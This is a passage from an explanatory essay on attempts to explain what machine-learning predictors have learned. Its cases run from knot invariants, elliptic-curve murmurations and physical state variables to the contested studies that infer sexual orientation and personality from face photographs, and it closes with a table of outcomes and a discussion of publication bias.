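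The three measurements describe a tube around the knot, inflated until it touches itself. Its surface, cut open and laid flat, is a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around the tube. If λ lies horizontally, it is just a length, while μ takes two numbers, its sideways lean and its height. The mathematicians on the team found that the three numbers combine into one, which they named the *natural slope*:

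slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × lean / (lean² + height²)

Re means the real part of a complex number. The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle and grows as the parallelogram tilts. For the stevedore knot, λ is 3.928, the lean is 0.724 and the height is 1.016, which gives a slope of about 1.83.

A linear model given only the slope also predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope recovers 100% of the network's accuracy above the baseline. The slope doesn't determine the signature exactly, and the network's errors on the other 22% of knots don't affect the recovered share.

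The slope is usually close to twice the signature. The team first conjectured that the difference is at most a constant times the volume of the space around the knot, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this. The team then generated about 36,000 unusual knots to look for counterexamples and found some. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why the conjecture fails. Each full twist added to three parallel strands of a knot lowers the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8, so the difference grows by about 1 per twist while the volume stays below a fixed limit.

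The team replaced the conjecture with a theorem:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here c is a constant, probably no more than 0.3, and r is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its narrowest point. Twisting shrinks r, which loosens the bound for exactly the knots that violated the conjecture. The team's data were exact, but the sample was biased because the ordinary knots in their datasets rarely have a very small r. X-rays from one hospital can be biased in the same way, since they may lack variation found at other hospitals.

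The slope has also helped with other questions. Cutting out a tube around a knot and gluing it back differently usually produces another hyperbolic space, and the theorem limits where the exceptions can lie. One well-known knot has a signature of −8 and a slope of about −18.2. Its exceptional gluings are numbered from 16 to 20, which is close to both the slope and twice the signature, ignoring signs. The theorem also limits how simple a surface in four dimensions can be if the knot is its edge.

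The same project also produced a result about the ways of reordering a set of objects. For certain pairs of orderings, mathematicians can draw a graph of the orderings in between and calculate a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. A 40-year-old conjecture holds that the graph determines the polynomial even without its labels. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from unlabelled graphs. The parts of the graphs that mattered most to its predictions contained unusually many connections of one type, although its input did not include the types. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two pieces, and they proved that the pieces determine the polynomial. Their split uses the labels, so it does not settle the old conjecture. They conjecture that every split of this kind works, which would settle the old conjecture, and found no exception in about three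 million graphs.

### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and number theorists study its solutions in whole numbers and fractions. The curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two, while y² + y = x³ − x has infinitely many. A curve's *rank* is 0 if it has finitely many solutions and at least 1 if it has infinitely many. Nobody knows a method that computes the rank of every curve.

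Counting a curve's solutions is much easier in clock arithmetic, where the numbers return to 0 on reaching a prime p. A curve has about p solutions on average, and its coefficient a_p is p minus the actual number. For example, y² + y = x³ − x has 16 solutions on an 11-hour clock, so its a_11 is 11 − 16 = −5.

*Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and colleagues, 2022) described each curve by its coefficients for the first 1,000 primes. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, separated curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1 with 96.1% precision, and rank 0 from rank 2 with 99.6%. According to Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024), the team had seen similar accuracy in 2020 and didn't know why, so Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out.

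Pozdnyakov took curves with similar *conductors*, a measure of a curve's complexity that depends on the primes at which it behaves badly. For each prime, he averaged a_p over all the curves of the same rank:

average(p) = (sum of a_p over the curves in the group) / (number of curves in the group)

The averages formed two waves that roughly mirrored each other. The effect is visible even in a small group. These are some of the averages for curves with conductors from 200 to 400, from He, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations*, a later account of the discovery:

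| Prime p | Average a_p, even rank | Average a_p, odd rank |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

Number theorists already knew that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions, which would make every value in the last column negative, but nobody had reported that the values change sign. When the team moved to larger conductors, the waves stretched in proportion and kept their shape. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found the same pattern in more than a billion curves and in related mathematical objects.

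The discovery depended on luck. The database happened to list curves by conductor, and the waves disappear under other orderings. Experts usually rescale the coefficients, which would have made the waves much smaller, but Pozdnyakov did not because he was inexperienced.

It is less clear how much of the classifier's success the waves explain. Quanta Magazine presents them as the reason it worked, and the average coefficients do differ by rank. But He and colleagues report that when they applied saliency curves and other interpretability tools to more sophisticated networks, they mostly found Mestre–Nagao sums, which are weighted sums of the a_p that number theorists had long used to estimate rank. So these networks mostly rely on a known concept. The new concept came from a person who looked at the data because a model had worked surprisingly well, so its connection to the model is weaker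 than the natural slope's connection to the knot network. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that someone could have spotted the waves in data from the 1950s.

### How much of the pattern mathematicians have proved

Nina Zubrilina, then a doctoral student at Princeton, proved an exact formula for the waves in modular forms, a much larger family of functions in which every elliptic curve has a corresponding function. Other mathematicians proved versions for further families, and *Murmurations in the Depth Aspect for Maass and Modular Forms* (2026) adds more. In these families, mathematicians can use "trace formulas" to calculate the averages they need.

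The pattern is harder to derive for elliptic curves themselves. Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) derives a form of it, but only by assuming other conjectures. Sawin and Sutherland proposed the first explicit formula in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025). They ordered curves by the size of A and B instead of by conductor, and averaged each curve's coefficients over a range of primes before averaging over curves. Their formula is an infinite sum of Bessel functions, which are wave-like, and it matches the data better as they include more curves.

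They proved a version that replaces primes with numbers that have no small prime factors. They say that extending this to primes seems very difficult, and they call the prospects of even a partial proof for the original ordering by conductor "grim". *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (Kumar, 2026) confirms that nobody has yet proved a full formula for elliptic curves. It also proves that a simpler result by Sawin and Sutherland, which sums over all whole numbers, still holds over much narrower ranges.

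### State variables that nobody could name

Physicists describe a moving system with *state variables*, the smallest set of numbers that fully describes its condition at a given moment. A swinging pendulum needs two, usually its angle and how fast the angle is changing. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a neural network can find such variables from video alone. The videos show nine filmed or simulated systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame.

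They first trained a network to predict the next video frames, passing the information through a short list of numbers. They then measured how these lists cluster to estimate how many variables the system needed. With two variables, the lists lie on a curved surface, and doubling the distance from any list takes in about four times as many neighbours. With four variables, it takes in about sixteen times as many. Finally, they trained a second network to compress each list into the estimated number of variables.

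It takes four variables to describe the state of a double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another. According to Columbia Engineering, the method's estimate was 4.7, which the team considered close enough. Chen and colleagues round their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Rounding gives the right answer here, but it relies on knowledge of physics in a method meant to work without any.

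The team then tried to identify the four variables. Two seemed to resemble the angles of the arms. IFLScience quotes the team as saying they compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no match.

This can be explained without an alien concept, because state variables are not unique. If someone replaces a pendulum's angle and speed with their sum and their difference, the two new numbers describe the pendulum just as completely, though neither is an angle or a speed. Nothing makes a network choose the physicist's variables over a mixture of them, and most mixtures are far more complicated than a sum. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) attributes the difficulty of finding state variables to this non-uniqueness, which arises even in simple systems.

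Chen and colleagues' results support the ordinary explanation. They trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from the unnamed ones. For the double pendulum, it recovered the two angles to within about 10 degrees on average and the two speeds with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second. So the unnamed variables contain much of the familiar information in scrambled form. The four known variables already fix the state of a double pendulum, so any other complete set must be a function of them, and there was no missing quantity to find.

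A flame or a lava lamp could in principle have a variable that physicists have overlooked, but there is no list of known variables for these systems to compare with the ones the network found. For now, the network's variables belong in the untranslated group. They are still useful for prediction. When a network predicts a video from its own earlier predictions, the picture soon blurs, but passing the predictions through the compact variables every few frames keeps it stable.

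### Recovering the law of gravity

*Symbolic regression* is an automatic search for a short formula that fits the data. According to *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), some programs only adjust the weights on a fixed list of terms. Others keep the formulas that do best and alter them to make new ones. A third kind first checks the data for properties such as symmetry, which let it break the problem into smaller ones.

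Lemos and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph neural network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. This type of network calculates an interaction for each pair of bodies. They then ran symbolic regression on the component that computes these interactions, and the resulting formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation.

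Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of search and found nothing like Newton's law, probably because their network was different. Their transformer received positions and had no particular place where a force would appear. Lemos and colleagues' network had a component for the force between two bodies, and its design assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion. Much of the translation was therefore complete before training began, and the researchers knew what a good answer would look like. Their result is good evidence for the kind of built-in structure that Posner and colleagues recommend, but weak evidence that people could recover an unknown law in the same way.

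Symbolic regression also can't return a concept that lacks a short definition, because it favours short formulas and builds them by recombining variables and operations that people supply.

### Whether short definitions make these quantities recombinations

The natural slope is a recombination by the test used for body mass index, since it can be defined in one line with terms that knot theorists already used. Davies and colleagues note that other mathematicians had defined similar quantities, though none had connected them to the signature. Murmurations are also recombinations, because each is an average of familiar numbers over a familiar kind of group.

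Calling a concept a minor rearrangement of older ones describes how people acquire it, not how much it matters. The test could otherwise seem unfair to mathematics, where every concept has a definition in older terms. A prime is a whole number with exactly two divisors, for example, but nobody would call primes a minor rearrangement of division. A knot theorist can learn the natural slope from its definition in a minute. Someone who has never heard of hyperbolic geometry would need years, but learning a field usually takes that long, and machine learning did not add to the time.

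The function that describes the waves fits the label least well. Its formula is long, and Peter Sarnak, who supervised Zubrilina, compares the function to the Airy functions, which physicists encountered in optics and eventually treated as basic objects. However, mathematicians derived this function by proof rather than extracting it from a network.

Yang-Hui He has proposed a stricter standard, the "Birch Test", named after Bryan Birch. A conjecture passes if an AI system produced it without human steering and if it is precise enough to state and hard enough to occupy mathematicians. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), he concludes that no major conjecture has passed, even though AI systems have settled several famous conjectures posed by people. The knot result fails because its discoverers could prove it themselves, and murmurations fail because people steered the search.

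He also describes a case that produced no conjecture. In 2017 he trained a network on Calabi–Yau manifolds, the shapes that string theorists use for hidden dimensions, to predict whole numbers that normally take long calculations to find. Its accuracy soon passed 90%. He concluded that "accuracy without interpretation is an oracle", because he could not say what the network had learned even though the data were exact and the right answers were known.

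## The dispute over reading sexual orientation and personality from faces

Photographs of faces are a harder case than knots or Calabi–Yau manifolds, because people choose how they look in photographs and researchers disagree about what the labels mean. Several teams have trained models that guess a person's sexual orientation from a photograph better than chance, but they still don't agree whether the models respond to the shape of the face or to things like make-up, glasses and camera angle.

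### The 2018 study of dating photographs

In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* that a neural network could tell gay people from straight people in photographs better than human judges could. They used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating website, about half showing people seeking a same-sex partner. They used VGGFace, an existing network trained to recognise celebrities, to convert each face into a list of numbers, and trained separate logistic regressions on those numbers for men and women.

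The model had an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women when given one photograph per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 when given five. Human judges, who saw the same photographs, had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.54.

Wang and Kosinski also trained a model on only the positions of points along the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. With five photographs per person it reached 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women, or about 85% and 61% of the main model's above-chance performance. The outline alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. Since people can't easily change the outline of their face, Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming was unlikely to explain this result.

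The faces the model rated most likely to belong to gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads, and those it rated most likely to belong to lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads. Wang and Kosinski connected this to the prenatal hormone theory, according to which unusual exposure to male sex hormones in the womb influences both sexual orientation and face shape. They wrote that the results gave the theory "strong support".

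### Make-up, glasses and camera angle

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that the average straight woman's face in the 2018 paper seemed to have eyeshadow and the average lesbian's didn't, and that the average gay man's face had traces of glasses.

They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people and more often said they liked how they looked in them, which suggests the difference is a matter of taste. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, moustache or goatee. Straight men reported slightly more tanned faces. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might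 explain their darker skin, but the survey found that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

To test how well such habits predict sexual orientation, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues imagined pairs of women, one of them a lesbian. Guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and flipping a coin when both or neither do, is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about traits such as hair length, lipstick and glasses, raises this to 70%, compared with 71% for Wang and Kosinski's model.

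That nearly complete recovery is overstated, because the answers describe a woman's habits over time, which several photographs would show better than one. Compared with the 0.83 from five photographs, the answers recover only about 60%. The essay also gives no such figure for men, for whom the model did best. And because the answers came from different people, they show that presentation could produce such a score, but not that the network used it.

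Camera angle also affects the apparent shape of a face. A low camera makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above, while gay men and lesbians more often shoot from straight ahead. These habits would produce the differences in jaws and foreheads that Wang and Kosinski reported, even if the groups had the same bone structure.

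The comparison with human judges is also weak because the judges had no training. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, points out that the model, by contrast, had learned from thousands of labelled photographs. People may see a baseball cap or a pair of glasses but not know how much weight to give it. Delavari's participants got better at judging retinal photographs after a short training, so a score from untrained judges is little evidence of what people can see.

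The same case study notes that the average faces came from the 100 people the model found most and least likely to be gay, which exaggerates the differences. It suggests splitting the photographs into two random groups, training a model to tell them apart, and comparing the resulting average faces. If those also looked different, the original average faces would mean much less.

### What the labels record

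Wang and Kosinski describe the people in their sample as self-identified gay or straight. But Dan Simpson points out on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science that the website recorded only whom users were looking for, which overlaps with identity but isn't the same. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) add that researchers have long treated identity, desire and behaviour as separate, and that reducing them to two categories loses a lot of information, especially for women.

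They also object that everyone in the sample was on a dating site and wanted other users to know whom they were seeking. Such people may signal their orientation on purpose, through their expression as well as their grooming. If gay men on one site have fewer beards, the difference may reflect that site more than gay men in general.

This matters for translation because a network learns whatever predicts the label. If the label means "is openly seeking a same-sex partner on this website", a perfect explanation of the network would explain what predicts that. It might not apply to gay people who aren't on the site or aren't out.

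Kosinski and Wang reply that correcting wrong labels would most likely make their model more accurate. That is right for random mistakes, which only add noise, but some mistakes aren't random. In a later paper, *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2018) found that dating-site users often gave the wrong gender for themselves, perhaps by leaving a default setting unchanged. A woman seeking men who is listed as male would appear in the data as a gay man with a feminine face, which is the pattern the hormone theory predicts. Leuner had reviewers remove the obvious cases, but they could only catch faces that looked clearly wrong for the listed gender.

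### Kosinski and Wang's replies

Kosinski and Wang defend the study in their *Author Note*, last updated in 2022. They report that the model was about as accurate on Facebook photographs as on those from the dating site. Human judges did no better on the dating photographs than people had done on standardised laboratory photographs in earlier studies, so the dating photographs weren't unusually revealing, at least to people. VGGFace had learned to recognise the same person across different pictures, which should make it focus on fixed features of the face. Kosinski and Wang had also cropped out most of the background, and heat maps showed that the model was using the face.

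The Facebook test comes closest to an external test, but it doesn't separate the two explanations. It used around 900 faces of white men, and the gay men were chosen partly because they had liked pages such as "I love being gay". As Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say, people had still selected and posted these pictures themselves. In an early social media study, people identified gay men with 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves and 52% from pictures posted by the men's friends.

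VGGFace's output reflects more than bone structure. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, in which a classifier trained on that output could tell happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time and picked out every face turned to the right among 576 images.

The evidence from human judges is also mixed. In one experiment that Gelman and colleagues describe, students identified sexual orientation correctly 60% of the time from photographs without glasses, jewellery or scars. *Inferences About Sexual Orientation* (2016), which reports five experiments, found that orientation is not visible from the face and attributed the earlier successes to a confounding variable.

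Kosinski and Wang now say that their study was never about the origins of sexual orientation, and that its agreement with the hormone theory supports the validity of the model but doesn't prove the theory. This reverses the original argument, which used the model's results to support the theory, and using both arguments together would be circular. The agreement is weak evidence for either the theory or the model, since even a real difference in face shape could come from genes, diet or the way people treat someone with a certain face.

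The original data have also been questioned. *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), published on the same blog as Simpson's post, reports an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski shared. The reanalysis shuffled the records, repeated the published selection procedure, and got AUCs below 0.57. It also could not reproduce the paper's counts. The paper lists 3,947 gay men, but five million shuffles of an earlier version of the files gave between 3,994 and 4,110.

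The shared files contain a little noise, added to protect privacy, which should change the results only slightly. Shuffling records shouldn't matter much either, so there is probably a serious error in the files, the original selection or the reanalysis. Andrew Gelman, who published the post, had not checked the code himself. Until somebody does, studies with other data are better evidence that photographs predict orientation.

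### Two replications, and what survived blurring

Leuner's master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria used 20,910 new dating-site photographs of people from many countries. It replicated both of Wang and Kosinski's models and added a third, whose input was each face blurred to 25 blocks of colour.

| What the model saw | Men, one photo | Women, one photo | Men, three photos | Women, three photos |
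|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face, through VGGFace | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Points marking face shape | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 25 blocks of colour | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Prediction therefore worked again, but with one photograph, 25 blocks of colour did as well as the shape of the face. The blocks recovered 72% of the full model's above-chance performance for men and 81% for women. They are too coarse to measure a jaw, but they do show how bright the picture is, and in Leuner's average faces the straight women and gay men were brighter. That difference could come from skin, make-up, lighting or a filter.

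The explanation replicated much less well than the prediction. In Wang and Kosinski's data, the outline of the face predicted sexual orientation at least as well as any other part, and this was their main evidence for a biological difference. In Leuner's data, the eyes predicted it best and the outline was among the worst predictors. Leuner's model also did better for women than for men, the reverse of the original result.

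Leuner then tested some of the rival explanations. When gay and straight men in the data were equally likely to have facial hair, the AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Making them equally likely to wear glasses had the same effect. So neither facial hair nor glasses alone explains the result for men.

Leuner concludes that head angle is not correlated with sexual orientation, but most of the measured correlations were statistically significant. The largest, 0.16, was for how far men tilt their heads to the side. If the angles follow a bell curve, that tilt alone would give an AUC of about 0.59, which is half as far above chance as the network's AUC for men. Sideways tilt can't explain the face-shape model's accuracy, because that model uses distances between points, which don't change when a head tilts that way. Leuner had also discarded photographs with steep camera angles, which makes any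 effect of angle harder to find.

Leuner also ran the models on three pairs of portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves, varying their glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle. Each of the three models gave the same answer for both pictures in every pair. Leuner puts the odds of this by chance at 1 in 512, but the calculation assumes the models are independent, and they had learned from the same photographs. The test is weak evidence because it used only six pictures, taken in similar light and similar clothes.

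A bigger problem is that all the photographs of straight people came from one general dating site, while about nine in ten of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. If the sites process photographs differently, a model could do well by recognising the site, as the COVID-19 classifiers did with their image sources. Leuner mentions that differences in image compression could have this effect. The difference in sources is a reason to treat the dissertation as weaker confirmation than its AUCs suggest.

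The other replication, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), found that gay people were more likely to wear glasses in their dating photographs and that gay men uploaded brighter ones. Wang masked the images step by step until only a thin border of background remained, and the border still predicted orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the brightness of each colour. These results are the clearest evidence that the photographs carry information that isn't in the face, though they don't show that the face carries none.

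### Personality, pay and the "Photo Big 5"

Economists have since applied similar methods to personality. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used LinkedIn photographs to score 96,000 business-school graduates on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They found that these scores, which they call the Photo Big 5, predict a person's pay, later career and the rank of their school, and that people tend to work in occupations that reward their traits.

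According to a 2025 draft by Guenzel and colleagues, the scores come from networks that another team trained on photographs of volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire, eventually 128,453 of them. In that team's tests, the photo scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait. Guenzel and colleagues compare this with the correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 that researchers usually find between people's answers about themselves and their coworkers' answers about them.

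The photo scores for conscientiousness and the other four personality traits each share between 2% and 13% of their variation with the questionnaire scores (the squared correlation). When a photo score predicts something else, such as pay, the prediction could come from the remaining 87% or more, which may have nothing to do with personality.

The researchers compared the first salaries of the fifth of graduates with the most "desirable" scores and the fifth with the least desirable. The gap was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. After they controlled for school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph such as smiling, glasses and blur, it fell to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. The gap between Black and White graduates, for comparison, was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The photo scores were only weakly related to grades and test scores, so they added information that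 employers don't already get from a transcript.

The pay result is weaker than it looks. Guenzel and colleagues didn't have actual salaries. They used estimates from the data company Revelio Labs, which are based on job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, so two people with the same job at the same firm get similar estimates even if their salaries differ. They also defined "desirable" as whatever mix of traits went with higher pay in the same data, which almost guarantees that people with desirable traits will appear to earn more. With 96,000 people, little of that gap is due to chance, but it shouldn't be read as a reward for traits that anyone had called desirable beforehand. Guenzel and colleagues say that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained.

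A LinkedIn photograph also reflects class, effort and attractiveness. A graduate from a wealthy family may have a better haircut, better teeth and a professional photographer, and may have got into a better school for reasons unrelated to personality. Guenzel and colleagues controlled for attractiveness, but not for family background, clothing or the cost of the photograph. For 273 people, they also scored a school directory photograph, taken about eight years earlier on average, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. This suggests that the scores reflect something lasting, but that could be social class.

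They do compare their results with older research that used questionnaires. In both, conscientiousness is associated with better results in education and extraversion with worse ones, which is some evidence that the scores track the traits they are named after. Agreeableness is less consistent, since it predicts a better-ranked school for men and a worse-ranked one for women.

The study doesn't attempt a translation, and leaves the mechanism to other researchers. The names of the five traits can hide this because they describe the questionnaire that supplied the labels. Nobody has said which features of a face produce a high score. In a 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a writer who was impressed by the paper concedes the same point about what the traits are. The business school's own summary, in Knowledge at Wharton, lists the way people present themselves in photographs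 as one possible link between face and personality.

The same question arises for predictions of political views. Kosinski and Wang say they noticed early on that a simple face-recognition program could infer political views as well as sexual orientation, and Kosinski published a study of political affiliation in 2021. If supporters of different parties groom or photograph themselves differently, a model could learn those differences.

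### Why the dispute persists

Under both explanations, a model should beat chance on pictures people chose and posted themselves, so repeating that experiment can't show which is right. Removing one cue at a time doesn't settle the question either. When Leuner balanced the photos for beards and the model still worked, a supporter of the face-shape explanation could attribute this to bone structure, and a critic to brightness or head tilt.

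Calling Bullshit's case study recommends measuring faces in three dimensions, which removes the effects of camera angle and lighting. Researchers would also need to include people from outside dating sites and to label sexual orientation by something other than whom a person openly seeks. Gelman and colleagues note that no representative collection of photographs of gay or straight people exists. Nobody has agreed on a test of this kind. Even in such a test, expression and body weight would affect the measured shape of a face, and the hormone theory would be only one of several possible explanations for a confirmed difference in bone structure.

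Kosinski and Wang also have less reason than their critics to settle the question. They say they wanted to warn gay people that ordinary software could expose them, and exposure is just as dangerous whether the software relies on glasses and lighting or on the shape of the jaw.

Translating such a model requires knowing which cues it uses. Glasses and eyeshadow are familiar concepts, and people had linked some such cues to orientation long before any network did. A difference between websites would be an artifact. A real difference in face shape would be a recombination of familiar concepts, since existing words describe it. Part of the signal may come from something else, and nobody has measured how much each source contributes.

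### What a wrong or right guess can cost

At least eight countries punish homosexuality or homosexual acts with death, according to Leuner, so even a mediocre predictor could do great harm. Gelman and colleagues suppose that 4% of people are gay and that a model classifies both gay and straight people correctly 90% of the time. Among 10,000 people, it would flag as gay 360 of the 400 gay people and 960 of the 9,600 straight people, so nearly three in four of those flagged would be straight.

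Such a model could still harm gay people. In Kosinski and Wang's example, their model ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using five photographs of each. Gay men make up 47 of the top 100 and nine of the top ten, so someone who used the model to pick out only a few men would mostly be right. But these figures come from the dating-site model, and Simpson expects such models to do much worse on people unlike those they were trained on. Dawei Wang found that blurring or masking a photograph offers little protection.

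The harm from reading personality is less severe but will probably come sooner, because some employers already use AI to screen applicants. Guenzel and colleagues say they don't advocate using photo scores in hiring. They worry that employers could reject people for faces they can't change, and that people would have less reason to work on their character if doing so didn't change their score. The scores also correlate at most 0.36 with people's own answers about themselves, so they would misjudge many applicants.

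## Counting the outcomes, and how publication distorts the count

Most of the earlier cases have at least a provisional outcome, unlike the dispute over faces. The table covers only predictors that somebody tried to explain, so it leaves out the personality scores from LinkedIn photographs. It also leaves out the two tests on planetary motion, where everyone knew the right answer in advance, and the catalogues of protein and DNA features, which don't belong to a single prediction.

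The list is hand-picked, and its cases are well documented, surprising or controversial, so the share of each outcome isn't an estimate of how often that outcome occurs.

| Predictor | Outcome | Evidence for the outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions from mug shots | Recombination | Moderate: similar results in 19,009 reserved cases, but only correlations | 58% for the two new features, 19% for all named features plus people's guesses |
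| Child-protection decisions from notes | Recombination | Moderate: one study, tested on reserved notes | 16% |
| Sudden cardiac death from heart tracings | Recombination | Moderate: the predictor worked in three countries, but the named pattern is very recent | Not reported |
| AlphaZero's chess ideas | Recombination, possibly a new concept | Weak: four players, no control group | Not measured |
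| Pneumonia from chest X-rays | Artifact | Strong: performance changed when researchers varied the artifact | 16% |
| COVID-19 from chest X-rays | Artifact | Strong: outside data and edited images agree | Not measured |
| Diet from knee X-rays | Artifact | Good: no plausible link to the knee | Not measured |
| Race from chest X-rays | Never translated | Strong that there is a signal, weak on its source | About 69% |
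| Sex from retinal photographs | Recombination for the named part | Moderate: five of 14 hypotheses held up | Roughly 40%, from mismatched studies |
| Survival from bowel-tumour slides | Recombination | Strong: pathologists separately found nearly the same feature | 2–19% |
| Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments | Recombination, possibly an artifact | Weak: 25 outside people | About 12%, but very uncertain |
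| Responses of neurons in visual cortex | Recombination | Good for the predictions, untested for the brain's wiring | Not measured |
| Knot signature from geometry | Recombination | Proof | None |
| Polynomials from graphs of orderings | Recombination | Proof | Not reported |
| Rank of elliptic curves | Recombination | Proof for related families only | Not measured |
| State variables from video | Never translated | Moderate: probably familiar variables in scrambled form | Not measured |
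| Properties of Calabi–Yau shapes | Never translated | One researcher's account | All |
| Sexual orientation from faces | Disputed | The prediction replicated, the explanation did not | Not measured |

Eleven of the 18 are recombinations, three are artifacts, three remain untranslated and one is disputed. None is clearly a new concept, though the chess ideas come close. Half the rows have no figure for the residual.

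The tally also depends on what counts as one case. The COVID-19 row covers hundreds of networks, and the tumour row covers several. If each network had its own row, artifacts would probably be the most common outcome.

### Failed explanations

A researcher who spends a year on an opaque predictor and can't explain it has little to publish. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but psychology gives a rough idea of how strongly journals filter results. For a *registered report*, a journal commits to publishing a study before anyone knows the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers had positive results, against 44% of 71 registered reports. If 44% were the true rate, a positive result would have been about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. This estimate is probably too high,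 because researchers may save registered reports for riskier ideas, and flexible analysis can turn a negative result into a positive one before submission.

A closer example from machine learning is *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with neural networks. Of 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat standard methods and four reported doing worse. McGreivy and Hakim also examined 60 papers on another type of network, which specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Of the papers with a faster method, 80% compared speeds in the abstract, while only 8% of those with a slower method did, and only 12% of the slower group mentioned the comparison anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

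The untranslated cases in the table mostly got attention because the prediction was newsworthy by itself. Gichoya and colleagues could report that they had found no explanation because it is alarming that a network can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, whether or not anyone knows how. A team that failed to explain a more ordinary predictor would more likely write a paper about its accuracy and leave out the attempt to explain it. Few outlets publish such failures on their own. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine learning should embrace negative results, cites a workshop at the NeurIPS conference as one exception.

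Published successes can be doubtful too, because a translation has to be something people can use and test, and few researchers check whether theirs is. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explaining AI models. Of these, 253 had titles or abstracts that referred to human evaluation, and only 128 of those (0.7% of the total) had tested their method on people. The search would miss a paper that described its test only in the main text, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be 7%. Some of the 128 tests were also weak, because researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

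### Rewards for novelty

A new method looks better when researchers compare it with a weak alternative. In the fluid-flow papers, 60 of the 76 claimed wins (79%) were over a standard method that was inefficient or far more precise than the task required. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, which won seven.

Whether a feature extracted from a model looks new depends on the list of known concepts it is compared with. A short list makes more features look new, as happened with grooming in the mug-shot study. Researchers who want to announce a discovery have little reason to make the list longer.

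Novelty also affects which features researchers study further. Wulczyn and colleagues found that several of their groups of tumour patches seemed to predict survival independently of the others, and they called for more work on all of them. The best-known follow-ups concern the group with the highest risk score, the tumour cells beside fat. If the other groups turn out to be artifacts, or have no clear description, researchers may never publish that.

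### Artifacts that nobody can check

Researchers usually expose an artifact by testing the model on data from another source. There are several large public collections of chest X-rays, which partly explains why all three artifacts in the table come from X-rays. In a field with only one collection, the same kind of mistake would look like a successful prediction, and someone might try to explain it. If the Alzheimer's result came from how the two studies handled blood samples, it could stay on the list of recombinations for years.

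Testing on outside data doesn't catch every artifact either, as DeGrave and colleagues found with the COVID-19 networks. Some of the cases counted as recombinations or untranslated may therefore be artifacts, and the race signal is an obvious candidate. A real feature is less likely to be miscounted as an artifact, since few people would publish a claim that a feature was an artifact without finding its source.

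### What people can name

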